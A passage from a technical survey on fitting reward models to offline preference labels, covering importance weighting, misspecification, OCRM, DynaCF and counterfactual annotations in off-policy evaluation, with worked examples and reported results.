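Let $b(x)$ be the probability of a pair $x$ under the data distribution, which supplied the labelled queries, and $q(x)$ its probability under a target distribution. The target contains the pairs on which the reward model should be accurate, such as counterfactual pairs that set the learned policy's behaviour against something better. If $\ell(x,y)$ is the Bradley–Terry loss on pair $x$ with label $y$, then

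$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\ell(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{b}\!\left[\frac{q(x)}{b(x)}\,\ell(x,y)\right].$$

The ratio $w(x)=q(x)/b(x)$ is the importance weight. For any fixed reward model, the average of $w(x_i)\,\ell(x_i,y_i)$ over the labelled queries is an unbiased estimate of the loss on the target. If comparisons of a lift with a fling make up 2% of the labelled queries and 30% of the target, each one gets a weight of 15.

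The equation requires the labelled queries to cover the target, because weighting cannot supply missing labels. If 30% of the target pairs contain a fling and no labelled pair does, the weighted loss silently leaves out that 30%. Exact weights would give some sign of the gap, because they would average about 0.7 over the labelled queries instead of about 1.

The equation also requires each answer to have the same probability for a given pair, whichever distribution the pair came from. This fails if people judged the older queries by a different standard, or reacted to something in the video that the recorded states leave out.

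For the same reason, a weight may depend on the pair but not on the answer. Suppose people prefer $A$ to $B$ 73% of the time, which corresponds to a difference in return of 1. If every win for $A$ gets half the weight of a win for $B$, the fitted difference falls to $1-\ln 2$, or 0.31. Neither more labels nor a better reward model would correct this.

### Estimating the ratio

If the log contains whole runs and the action probabilities of both policies are known, the ratio for one trajectory is easy to write down. The starting-state and transition probabilities cancel, which leaves

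$$\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_{\pi_b}(\tau)} = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

When both distributions draw the two trajectories of a pair independently, the pair's weight is the product of the two ratios. Computing this weight requires no dynamics model, but the product can become very large. If the learned policy is 1.2 times as likely as the behaviour policy to take each action in a 50-step trajectory, the trajectory's ratio is $1.2^{50}$, or about 9,100. A pair of such trajectories has a weight of about 83 million.

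A few huge weights leave the fit at the mercy of a few labels. The effective sample size measures this:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals the number of labels when all weights are equal, and it is close to 1 when one weight is far larger than the rest combined. Suppose the behaviour policy picks between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the learned policy picks the first with probability 0.6. Although the policies are nearly the same, the ratio at each step is 1.2 or 0.8, with a mean square of 1.04. The weight for a pair of 50-step trajectories multiplies 100 of these ratios, so its mean square is $1.04^{100}$, or about 50, and 1,000 labels have an effective sample size of about 20.

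The cancellation works only from the start of a run, so the weight for a segment cut from the middle also needs the ratio of how often each policy reaches the segment's first state. Without this ratio, the weights correct for the difference in the policies' actions within the segment, but not in where the segments start. Multiplying in the ratios for all the earlier actions in the run corrects this, but makes the product longer.

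The behaviour policy's probabilities may also be unknown, for example when a person operated the robot. A model trained to imitate the logged actions can estimate them, but errors compound here too. If every step's ratio is 2% too high, a pair with 100 steps in total gets 7.2 times the weight it should have.

A classifier avoids action probabilities altogether. It learns to separate counterfactual pairs, which represent the target, from pairs drawn like the labelled queries. With equal numbers of both, its ideal output for the probability that $x$ is counterfactual is $p(x)=q(x)/(q(x)+b(x))$, so

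$$w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}.$$

A classifier output of 0.5 gives a weight of 1, and 0.9 gives 9. If there are unequal numbers of recorded and counterfactual pairs, the ratio must be multiplied by the number of recorded pairs divided by the number of counterfactual pairs. The classifier also accounts for any rule used to select the queries, because it is trained on pairs that have already passed through that rule.

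The formula is very sensitive when the classifier's output is near 1, where a change from 0.990 to 0.995 raises the weight from 99 to 199. The classifier also uses any difference it can find. If rollouts of a learned dynamics model are slightly smoother than real motion, a strong classifier will recognise every recorded pair and give all of them a weight near zero. Restricting the classifier to a few features relevant to the reward would reduce this problem, but it might then miss a difference that matters.

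Several adjustments trade bias against variance. The entries below follow from the definitions, not from experiments with preference labels.

| Weight | Bias in the estimated target loss | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ratio | None, if the data cover the target | Can grow exponentially with trajectory length |
| Ratio from a classifier or an imitated behaviour policy | From errors in the ratio, which more preference labels do not remove | Depends on how extreme the estimates are |
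| Self-normalised: divided by the sum of the weights | Small, and shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ | Usually lower than with the exact ratio |
| Clipped: $\min(w,c)$ | Towards the data distribution | Limited by $c$ |
| Flattened: $w^\eta$ with $\eta$ between 0 and 1 | Towards the data distribution | Falls as $\eta$ approaches 0 |

Self-normalising the weights helps estimate a loss, but it does not change which reward model minimises that loss, because the weights have the same sum for every candidate reward model. It affects the fit only indirectly, for example by changing the size of the loss relative to a regularisation penalty.

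### Four trajectories and one parameter

A small invented example shows how weighting can work as intended and still make the policy worse. The reward model has a single parameter $\theta$ and predicts a return of $\theta x$, where $x$ is a measured feature of the trajectory.

| Trajectory | $x$ | True return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 1 |

Of 100 labelled queries, 90 compare A with B and 10 compare C with D. In both pairs $x$ differs by 1, so the model gives the trajectory with the larger $x$ the same chance of winning, $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The true chances are 0.731 for B over A and 0.269 for D over C. With the expected number of each answer, the best single value is the average

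$$0.9\times 0.731 + 0.1\times 0.269 = 0.685,$$

which gives $\theta = \ln(0.685/0.315) = 0.78$. The model then ranks D highest. C is the best trajectory, so the policy error is $2-1=1$.

Now suppose counterfactual rollouts show that the choice between C and D is the relevant one, and the target has 10% A–B pairs and 90% C–D pairs. The weights are 1/9 and 9, the average becomes 0.315, and $\theta$ becomes −0.78. The model now correctly ranks C above D. But because $\theta$ is negative, the model predicts the highest reward for A, which has the smallest $x$, and the policy error rises to 2. If a constraint limits the policy to C and D, it picks C and the policy error is 0.

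The weighted fit also relies on far fewer labels. Its effective sample size is

$$\frac{100^2}{90\times(1/9)^2+10\times 9^2} \approx 12.$$

Clipping recovers part of the loss, but moves the fit back towards the data distribution.

| Weights | C–D share of total weight | $\theta$ | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10% | 0.78 | 100 |
| Clipped at 1 | 50% | 0 | 36 |
| Clipped at 3 | 75% | −0.47 | 18 |
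| Full | 90% | −0.78 | 12 |

With clipping at 1, the model predicts the same return for all four trajectories, and the choice between them is arbitrary.

The problem arises because one parameter has to fit two kinds of pair that need opposite values. If each kind had its own parameter, the fitted difference would be 1 for B over A and −1 for D over C, whatever the weights, because multiplying the weights of all the queries that affect a parameter by the same number does not change its best value. The fitted rewards would still not show whether B or C is better, because no query links the two pairs and only a new label can supply that link.

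### Why a correct model does not need weights

The example illustrates a general result from statistics. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) studies models fitted to inputs from one distribution and used on another. It shows that, for large samples, the best weight is the ratio of the two densities if the model is misspecified, and equal weights are best if it is correct. For moderate samples, the best choice lies in between.

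Tian (2024) gives a short proof in *Lecture 3*. If some reward model in the class predicts the right probability of each answer for every pair, it has the lowest possible expected loss on each pair, so it also has the lowest average loss however the pairs are weighted. The policy-error identity shows which errors matter most, but when all the errors tend to zero together, emphasising some of them gains nothing in the long run.

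Weighting still adds noise. If D's true return were 3 instead, $\theta=1$ would be correct for both kinds of pair and both fits would centre on 1. But the usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of 0.23 with equal weights and 0.64 with full weights. The chance of a negative $\theta$, which would reverse the whole ranking, rises from practically zero to about 3%.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, made the case against weighting correct models much stronger. Shimodaira had compared equal weights only with other weights. Ge and colleagues prove that no method of any kind beats the unweighted fit by more than a constant factor in the worst case. With enough data, its excess loss on the target is of order

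$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathcal I_T\,\mathcal I_S^{-1}\big)}{n},$$

where $\mathcal I_S$ measures how precisely the data determine each parameter and $\mathcal I_T$ how much the target loss depends on it. The corresponding bound for the weighted fit is at least as large, and it also needs a limit on the weights. In the example with D's return changed to 3, the trace is 1 for the unweighted fit and its counterpart for the weighted fit is 8.1, which is 100 divided by the effective sample size.

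Logistic regression, which has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward, is one of the paper's worked cases. But the guarantee holds only when the number of labels exceeds a threshold on the order of $d^4(1+r^6)$, for $d$ features and a shift of size $r$. With ten features, that is about 10,000 labels even before accounting for the shift. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold may not be tight, but studies of offline preference learning often use fewer than 100 labels.

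Ge and colleagues show that when the model is misspecified, the unweighted fit can converge to the wrong parameters, while the weighted fit converges to the best ones for the target. They prove the weighted fit optimal only for certain constructed cases.

The weights can matter even when the model is flexible. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, analysed kernel ridge regression, which covers models from straight lines to very flexible curves. The fit converges to the best approximation within the model's class, and that approximation depends on the weights whenever the class excludes the true function. A flexible class can exclude it too, for instance when the class contains only smooth functions and the true one jumps. A reward that drops sharply the moment the kettle tips over would be such a case.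 Gogolashvili and colleagues also prove that clipping the weights at a well-chosen threshold can make the fit converge faster than using the exact weights.

A reward model can be misspecified because it lacks an input. People may penalise a grasp because they see water dripping from the kettle, while the network receives only joint angles. The model of human answers can also be wrong. If one answer in ten is random and the fit ignores this, a true reward difference of 1 looks like 0.89 and one of 3 looks like 2.28. A reward model with one scale for all pairs cannot match both, so weighting the queries will change the fitted scale. In this simple case the weights do not change the ranking of trajectories, so policies that depend only on the ranking would not improve.

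### Networks that fit every label

Long training can also remove the effect of weights, whether or not the model is correct. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 small images and weighted one class by up to 256 times as much as the other. The class weights changed the network's decisions early in training, but the effect faded over 1,000 passes through the data. By the end, networks trained with different class weights agreed on 82% of test images, taking the majority vote of nine runs for each weight. Networks that differed only in their random initialization agreed on 78%.

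A network that can classify every training example correctly does not have to sacrifice one to fit another. The shape of the logistic loss completes the explanation. Suppose the reward model ranks a labelled pair correctly by a large margin $m$, the fitted return of the preferred segment minus that of the other. The loss is then close to $e^{-m}$, and a weight $w$ turns it into

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln w)}.$$

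A weight of 9 thus has the same effect as subtracting 2.2 from the margin. This is a large change when margins are around 1, but a negligible one once continued training has pushed them to 50.

Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large network parameters, and batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network, each restored part of the weighting's effect. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. They object that the strength of the weighting then depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty, and nobody knows how to set the penalty to get the right amount of weighting. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, reports consistent results.

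Later theory explained and qualified the finding. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain it formally in terms of the solutions that gradient descent favours. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) summarises this line of work as finding that weights can still affect performance on new data when training stops after finitely many steps. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) attributes the problem to losses with an exponential tail, such as the logistic loss, and shows that losses with a polynomial tail restore the effect of weighting. If the loss falls like $1/m$, where $m$ is the margin, a weight of 9 gives $9/m$, which equals the unweighted loss at one ninth of the margin, and this factor stays the same as margins grow.

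The Bradley–Terry loss has an exponential tail, so the problem applies to preference learning. A network with thousands of parameters can fit all 60 labels, including any mistakes, unless the same pair appears with contradictory answers. Anyone who weights queries should therefore stop training early or regularise, and check that the weights still change the predictions when training ends. A loss with a polynomial tail is another option, but its fitted differences would no longer give Bradley–Terry probabilities.

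### Off-policy corrected reward modeling

The published method closest to importance weighting of labelled queries comes from research on language models. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat a prompt as the state and a whole response as a single action. Their labels compare responses from an early version of the model. As training changes the model's writing, the reward model must score responses unlike any that were labelled, and its scores keep rising while quality stalls or falls. The labels are fixed, as in offline preference learning, but the policy can generate any number of new responses because this requires no physical environment.

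The method, OCRM, alternates between the two kinds of training:

1. Fit a reward model to the labelled pairs with equal weights.
2. Train the policy on that reward for 100,000 responses with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
3. Weight each labelled pair by the probability of both its responses under the current policy $\pi^i$, divided by their probability under the original policy $\pi^1$.
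4. Refit the reward model to the same labels with these weights.
5. Reset the estimates of future reward, and penalise distance from $\pi^i$ instead of $\pi^1$.
6. Return to step 2.

In symbols, the weight for responses $a_1$ and $a_2$ to prompt $s$ is

$$w=\frac{\pi^i(a_1\mid s)\,\pi^i(a_2\mid s)}{\pi^1(a_1\mid s)\,\pi^1(a_2\mid s)}.$$

A language model gives every response positive probability, so the labelled pairs formally cover the target and the ratio is computable. The weight does not depend on which response won.

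Ackermann and colleagues attribute the decline to misspecification explicitly, since they assume that no reward model in the class matches human judgement. They prove that if no weight exceeds $W$ and no pair's loss exceeds $C$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the weighted fit's excess loss on the current policy's pairs is at most

$$4W\,\mathfrak R_N + W C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}},$$

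for $N$ labels and a measure $\mathfrak R_N$ of how flexible the reward model is. Doubling $W$ therefore quadruples the number of labels needed to keep the second term the same. The theorem is about the accuracy of the reward model, and Ackermann and colleagues say that it does not guarantee convergence to the best policy.

They also derive an upper bound on how much worse the unweighted fit can be, and argue that this bound stays positive even with unlimited labels. But a positive upper bound doesn't show that the unweighted fit is worse, since that depends on the misspecification.

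Their first experiment uses a two-dimensional action, a bumpy reward and a reward network with only four hidden units, too few to fit the whole reward surface. With the exact weights, three rounds brought the policy close to the best possible one, while ordinary PPO stalled. This setting favours weighting most, because the model is badly misspecified and the ratio involves a single low-dimensional action.

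The main experiments train models to summarise posts and answer requests. A large reward model replaces people as both labeller and judge. The table shows the percentage of responses that the judge scored above the reference response. DPO fits the policy to the labels without fitting a reward model. Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO) multiplies the DPO loss by the policy's probability of both responses. Pythia and Qwen are families of open language models, and the numbers give their size in billions of parameters.

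| Task and model | DPO | WPO | PPO | OCRM, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1 | 43.7 ± 0.7 | 47.0 ± 2.2 | 62.9 ± 2.7 | 73.6 ± 1.7 |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5 | 76.1 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8 | 64.8 | 64.5 | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9 | 70.3 | 71.5 | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1 | 12.4 | 10.9 | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 1.5 | 67.6 | 64.5 | 66.1 | 69.5 |

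The first row averages three runs, and the others show one run each. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, a related algorithm called GRPO replaced PPO. OCRM beat the alternatives in every row. In a timed comparison, it took 19% longer than PPO. When a commercial language model replaced the reward model as labeller and judge, OCRM scored 70.4% and PPO 57.0%.

WPO's weight lacks the denominator, so it is a correct importance weight only if the original policy gave all responses equal probability. Ackermann and colleagues write that WPO consistently improved on DPO, but in their table it did so in only three of the six rows.

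The results show that the whole procedure outperforms plain PPO, but they are weak evidence that the weights help. To control the variance, Ackermann and colleagues compute the ratio against a mixture of 90% of the original distribution and 10% of the current one, which caps it at 10, and then flatten it by raising it to the power $\eta=0.001$. No weight can then exceed $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002. A weight of 0.5 would require a pair that is roughly $10^{300}$ times less likely under the current policy than under the original one. Unless the two policies differ by an astronomical factor on many pairs, the refitted reward model is close to an unweighted one.

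Ackermann and colleagues suggest that this setting approximates the geometric mean of the ratios for individual tokens, the word pieces that make up a response. For a 106-token response, the geometric mean would need an exponent of 1/106, or about 0.009, which is nine times as large as this setting.

Their ablation suggests the same. On the 1-billion model, in single runs, PPO scored 59.6% and three rounds of OCRM scored 71.7%. PPO with the original reward model but the new reference for the distance penalty scored 67.5%, achieving about two thirds of the gain. The remaining four points could come from the weights, the refit itself or chance, since separate runs of these methods varied by two or three points. Larger values of $\eta$, up to 0.03, also beat PPO but showed no trend. The paper lacks a run that keeps every other change but refits the reward model with equal weights.

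The success of the new reference is consistent with the four-trajectory example, where the weighted fit worked only when the policy's choice was limited to C and D. A reward model refitted for one region may be worse elsewhere, so it makes sense to keep the policy near that region.

### Lowering the weight of unreliable comparisons

Counterfactuals can also set weights without a target distribution. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which also concerns language models, uses them to find comparisons that a reward model gets right for the wrong reason. For example, the model may learn that long, well-formatted answers tend to win and then score the formatting instead of the content.

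Before training, simple rules edit the winning response of each pair in ways that should not affect its quality. They remove headings and bullet points, cut repeated sentences, or replace confident phrases with neutral ones. The results correspond to the edited copies of trajectories. A filter rejects copies that share too few words with the original, and copies of mathematical or code answers must keep every number.

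During training, the current reward model scores the original and the copies. Let $m_i$ be its margin for the winner of pair $i$ over the loser, and $m_{i,k}$ the margin after edit $k$. The sensitivity of the pair and its weight are

$$s_i=\frac1{K_i}\sum_k |m_i-m_{i,k}| + \mu\,\frac1{K_i}\sum_k \mathbf 1[m_{i,k}<0], \qquad w_i=\max(0.1,\;1-s_i).$$

The second sum counts edits that reverse the predicted winner, with a penalty $\mu$. If the margin is 1.0 and two edits change it to 0.9 and 0.6, the average change is 0.25. Neither edit reverses the winner, so the weight is 0.75. A pair without a valid copy keeps its full weight.

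Liu and colleagues trained reward models of two sizes on human comparisons and tested how often the models ranked pairs correctly on RM-Bench, a benchmark with deliberately misleading styles.

| Reward model | Ordinary fit, all pairs | DynaCF, all pairs | Ordinary fit, hard pairs | DynaCF, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 69.0 | 73.1 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 72.2 | 74.2 | 49.8 | 54.4 |

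Scores on two other benchmarks also rose, though the larger model's score on one of them rose only from 67.9 to 68.0. DynaCF trained for one pass through the data, and Byrd and Lipton found that weights still have an effect at that stage. The extra scoring adds about 12% to the computation.

The timing of the weights mattered a great deal. Computing sensitivities once before training lowered the smaller model's score to 66.4, from 69.0 with the ordinary fit. Computing them once after a short warm-up gave 67.7, and updating them frequently gave the full gain. Liu and colleagues explain that an untrained reward model has not yet learned its shortcuts, so its sensitivities identify the wrong pairs.

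DynaCF's weights depend on the answer, so they are not importance weights. The edits apply only to the winner. A formatted response that wins may lose weight, but if it loses to a plain one, the winner has no formatting to remove and the pair can keep its full weight. This shifts the fit against formatting, which is desirable if people's answers or the reward model overvalue it. But if people have good reason to prefer a clearly laid-out response, it also weakens a true preference, as when halving the weight of $A$'s wins reduced a difference of 1 to 0.31. The benchmarks reward resistance to style, so they may not reveal this effect. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy and leave interactive training to future work.

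The same idea could apply to robot trajectories if some edits clearly should not affect the judgement. For example, replacing the movements of the arm that stirs the pot with other recorded ones, as CoDA does, should not change which kettle grasp is better. If the margin changed a lot, that would show that the reward model relies on the pot. Editing the grasp itself would be unsuitable because it may change what the person cares about.

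### What is missing for recorded trajectories

No published method appears to weight a fixed set of labelled trajectory queries by their relevance to counterfactual trajectories, though one may exist among the newest papers. OCRM applies a weighted loss to written responses, with ratios computed from known policies. DynaCF uses counterfactuals to judge whether a comparison is reliable, not whether it is relevant to the policy.

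These parts could be combined, although nobody seems to have tested the combination. Rollouts of the learned policy and of rival candidates, such as those in Sim-OPRL, would define the target distribution. A classifier with a few reward-relevant features would estimate the ratios, and clipping them would keep the effective sample size tolerable. After the refit, a constraint would keep the new policy close to the behaviour in the target distribution.

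The small number of labels is the main obstacle. With 60 labelled pairs of 50-step segments and the two nearly identical policies described above, the action ratios alone would leave an effective sample size of about 1. Only mild weights are usable with so few labels, and they change little. Mild weights are most likely to be worthwhile when there are thousands of labels, the reward model clearly misfits some of them, and no more can be collected.

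If people can still answer queries, collecting a few well-chosen labels is better than giving existing ones a large weight. In the four-trajectory example, ten more comparisons of C with D would double the effective sample size for the same target, from 12 to about 25. One comparison of B with C would provide some direct evidence about that pair, which no reweighting of the other hundred labels can do.

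## Using labels on counterfactual trajectories without adding bias

Generated trajectories can be added to the training data once they have labels. A person can label them, as in Sim-OPRL, or the current reward model can. The designer can also assume the label, as in PREFINE and PREFORL, which train a policy on the assumption that the generated run is worse than the recorded one. Labels from a reward model or an assumption take no human time, so there can be thousands of them, and their errors can outweigh a few dozen human answers.

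### Correct additions, wrong average

Adding labels can distort an estimate even when every label is correct. The clearest account of this comes from a related problem, off-policy evaluation, where the goal is to estimate a policy's expected return from data that another policy produced. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) proposes asking experts about actions that nobody took. For example, a clinician might estimate how a patient would have fared under another treatment. The answer, called an annotation, is a number rather than a preference, and it is used to evaluate a policy, not to train one.

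The obvious approach is to add each annotation to the log as a new episode. Suppose that the kettle is empty half the time and full half the time, and that every policy earns 1 with an empty kettle and 0 with a full one. The log has 100 episodes of each, so the average is 0.5. A person then annotates the 100 full-kettle episodes with the result of a different grasp and correctly writes 0 each time. With the annotations as new episodes, the average becomes

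$$\frac{100\times 1+200\times 0}{300}=0.33.$$

The annotations are correct, but the data now contain twice as many full kettles as empty ones. In Tang and Wiens's example, the extra annotation is in the better context and raises the estimate from 0.5 to 2/3.

### Sharing out the weight of an episode

To correct this, they give every recorded episode a total weight of 1 and divide it between the recorded outcome and the annotations. If they split each full-kettle episode's weight equally, the full kettles still count as 100 episodes and the average returns to 0.5.

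For a problem with a single decision, take an episode with state $s$, action $a$ and reward $r$, and let $g^{\tilde a}$ be the annotation for another action $\tilde a$. The estimate from this episode is

$$\hat v = w^{a}\,\frac{\pi_e(a\mid s)}{\pi_{b^+}(a\mid s)}\,r+\sum_{\tilde a\neq a} w^{\tilde a}\,\frac{\pi_e(\tilde a\mid s)}{\pi_{b^+}(\tilde a\mid s)}\,g^{\tilde a},$$

where $\pi_e$ is the policy under evaluation. The weights are non-negative, sum to 1, and are zero wherever an annotation is missing. The denominator $\pi_{b^+}(a\mid s)$ is the share of all the weight in state $s$ that falls on action $a$, whether from recordings or annotations. It replaces the behaviour policy's probability in the usual ratio.

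Suppose 80% of the logged grasps are quick and 20% are slow, and the new policy grasps slowly 90% of the time. Quick grasps always earn 0 and slow ones always earn 1, so the new policy's value is 0.9. Ordinary importance weighting multiplies the reward of a slow grasp by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, so each episode contributes either 4.5 or 0, with a standard deviation of 1.8. With complete annotations and equal weights, $\pi_{b^+}$ is 0.5 for both grasps, and every episode contributes exactly 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

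With several decisions, an annotation has to cover the rest of the run. It is the expected return from taking the other action now and following the evaluated policy afterwards. With equal weights, the estimate works backwards from the last step:

$$v_t=\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)\,(r_t+\gamma v_{t+1})+\sum_{\tilde a\neq a_t}\pi_e(\tilde a\mid s_t)\,g_t^{\tilde a}.$$

Every factor in the weights is now a probability and cannot exceed 1, which avoids the long products of ratios that make importance weights on trajectories unreliable. However, the estimate relies heavily on the annotator. If the evaluated policy is deterministic, the estimate follows the recorded run up to the first step where the policy would have chosen a different action, and uses the annotation for everything after it.

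### Bias and variance

Tang and Wiens prove that the estimate is unbiased if the annotations are right on average and every action the evaluated policy might take appears in the recordings or the annotations. Ordinary importance weighting requires all of those actions to appear in the recordings.

If the annotations for action $a$ are off by $\varepsilon(s,a)$ on average, the bias in the single-decision case is

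$$\mathbb E_{s,\;a\sim\pi_e}\!\left[\left(1-\frac{\bar W(a\mid s,a)\,\pi_b(a\mid s)}{\pi_{b^+}(a\mid s)}\right)\varepsilon(s,a)\right],$$

with $\bar W(a\mid s,a)$ the average weight of the recorded outcome when the log contains action $a$. The bracket is the share of the weight on $a$ that comes from annotations. In the grasp example this is 80% for slow grasps, so an annotator who overrates them by 0.5 adds a bias of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. A longer log would not reduce it.

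The variance result assumes complete and correct annotations, equal weights, and annotations as noisy as real rewards. The variance for one episode is then

$$\mathbb V_s\big[V^{\pi_e}(s)\big]+\mathbb E_s\Big[\sum_a \pi_e(a\mid s)^2\,\sigma^2(s,a)\Big],$$

where $V^{\pi_e}(s)$ is the policy's value in state $s$ and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the reward. Ordinary importance weighting divides each term of the sum by $\pi_b(a\mid s)$, which makes it larger, and adds a further term for the luck of which action the log happens to contain. That luck caused the whole standard deviation of 1.8 in the example.

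The guarantee no longer holds when annotations are missing, because the weights then differ between otherwise identical episodes. The variance can then exceed that of ordinary importance weighting. Tang and Wiens suggest replacing each missing annotation with the average of the available annotations for the same state and action.

They tested the method on a simulator of sepsis treatment, with 50 logs of 1,000 episodes each. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error, on a return scale from −1 to 1), the rank correlation between estimated and true values across policies, and how often the estimate correctly showed whether a policy was better than the behaviour policy.

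| Use of annotations | Error | Rank correlation | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 0.60 | 76.5% |
| Added as new trajectories | 0.128 | 0.09 | 50.0% |
| Added, with weights per trajectory | 0.097 | 0.42 | 64.3% |
| Shared weights at each step | 0.013 | 0.995 | 95.7% |
| Same, annotator assumes the behaviour policy afterwards | 0.070 | 0.96 | 86.8% |
| Same, after a correction | 0.028 | 0.98 | 90.1% |

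The second row used perfect annotations, but the resulting judgments were still no better than chance. The last two rows address the difficulty that clinicians know how patients fare under current practice but can hardly imagine a whole course of treatment under an unfamiliar policy. The correction fits a model of the environment to the logged data, estimates how much outcomes differ between current practice and the unfamiliar policy, and subtracts that difference from each annotation.

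All the annotations came from the simulator, so the 0.013 is what an annotator who knows the right answer could achieve. Noise made the results only slightly worse, even with a standard deviation of 1. Tang and Wiens list human experiments and annotations in the form of preferences as future work.

### When the annotations are wrong

Both of them took part in a follow-up that is much less favourable to their estimator. Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *CANDOR*, study single decisions with annotations that may be biased. They recommend using the annotations only to fit a reward model $\hat R^+$, and estimating the policy's value by

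$$\frac1N\sum_i\left[\hat R^+(s_i,\pi_e)+\frac{\pi_e(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_b(a_i\mid s_i)}\big(r_i-\hat R^+(s_i,a_i)\big)\right],$$

where $\hat R^+(s_i,\pi_e)$ is the model's average reward under the evaluated policy. An error in the model enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If it overrates slow grasps by 0.5, the first term is too high by 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Slow grasps make up 20% of the log and have a ratio of 4.5, so the second term is too low by 0.2 × 4.5 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the errors cancel.

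The cancellation requires known ratios and recorded examples of every action that the evaluated policy might take. If the log contains no slow grasp, the 0.45 does not cancel. Tang and Wiens's estimator can still evaluate such a policy, but only by relying on the annotations. The estimate is therefore protected against bad annotations only if the log already has the coverage that people wanted the annotations to supply.

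Mandyam and colleagues tested the estimators on hospital records of potassium treatment, with 100 annotations from a language model. Their own estimator had the lowest error, and Tang and Wiens's had the highest, above even those that ignored the annotations. *APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) used language models to predict patients' potassium and sodium levels after a different dose, then converted each prediction into a reward with a known formula. The annotations helped most when the evaluated policy differed greatly from the recorded one, and the gains diminished as annotations accumulated. Preference learning has no such formula, so it could use only the prediction step.

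Some annotations are not worth having even for nothing. Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work this out for the CANDOR estimator. Considering one state and action at a time, they find that a first annotation does no harm if

$$\varepsilon^2\le(1-\pi_b)\left(\frac{n+1}{n}\,\sigma^2-\Delta\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded rewards for that state and action and $\Delta$ is how much the annotation's variance exceeds that of a real reward. With $\pi_b=0.2$, $n=4$ and $\sigma^2=1$, an annotation as noisy as a real reward can be off by as much as 1. If $\Delta$ is 1, the limit falls to about 0.45.

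If $\Delta$ is 2, the first annotation always does harm, but a large batch can still help because the noise averages out. With a bias of 0.3, the formula for larger batches gives a net gain only with eight or more annotations. Compared with using no annotations, choosing them with such effects in mind reduced the mean squared error by 21% in a simulated clinic and by 11% in a teaching task with language-model annotations. Xiang and colleagues cover only single decisions.

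### What carries over to comparisons

None of these papers trains a reward model on comparisons, so the step from annotations to preference labels is a matter of reasoning.

The kettle error distorts an average over situations, whereas a Bradley–Terry fit estimates a difference in return for each pair. Suppose a slow grasp has a return 1 higher than a quick one when the kettle is full, so people prefer it 73% of the time. Another 100 correctly labelled comparisons with full kettles make the estimate of that 73% more precise without shifting it, and they do not change the estimate for empty kettles. If the model is correct, extra pairs, like weights, therefore add no bias in large samples.

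Under misspecification, the mix of pairs matters. One precaution, modelled on Tang and Wiens's rule, would be to split a total weight of 1 evenly between each recorded query and its generated variants. A query with three variants would then have a weight of 1/4, as would each variant. This preserves the recorded mix of situations, which is desirable only if that mix is a sensible target.

The kettle error can also return after the reward has been fitted, if the generated runs are added to the log used to train or evaluate the policy. Full kettles then look twice as common as they are again. It is safer to use the generated pairs only for the reward model and to take the policy's starting states from the original log.

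Wrong labels bias the fit even when the reward class contains the true reward. Suppose a generated run's true reward is 1 higher than a recorded run's, and people compare the two 100 times. The generated run wins about 73 times. If we then add 100 labels on the assumption that the generated run is worse, its share of wins drops to 36.5% and the fitted reward difference drops from 1 to −0.55.

Assumed labels can distort the fit even when they rank the two runs correctly, too. If the generated run is worse by 1, people still choose it 27% of the time, but the assumed labels always mark it as worse. With 100 human labels and 100 assumed ones, the fitted difference is 1.86 instead of 1, and with assumed labels alone it grows without limit. The two runs are still ranked correctly, but if the network shares parameters between trajectories, the exaggeration may carry over to other trajectories.

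The cancellation in CANDOR suggests guarding against bias by having people label a random sample of the generated pairs. The learner would compute the loss on all generated pairs with automatic labels, then add the average amount by which the human labels change the loss on the sample. Mistakes in the automatic labels enter both parts and cancel on average. The amount of human labeling this saves depends on how well the automatic labels predict human answers. Labeling every generated run as worse doesn't distinguish good generated runs from bad ones, so it would add next to nothing to the human labels.

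### When the reward model labels its own pairs

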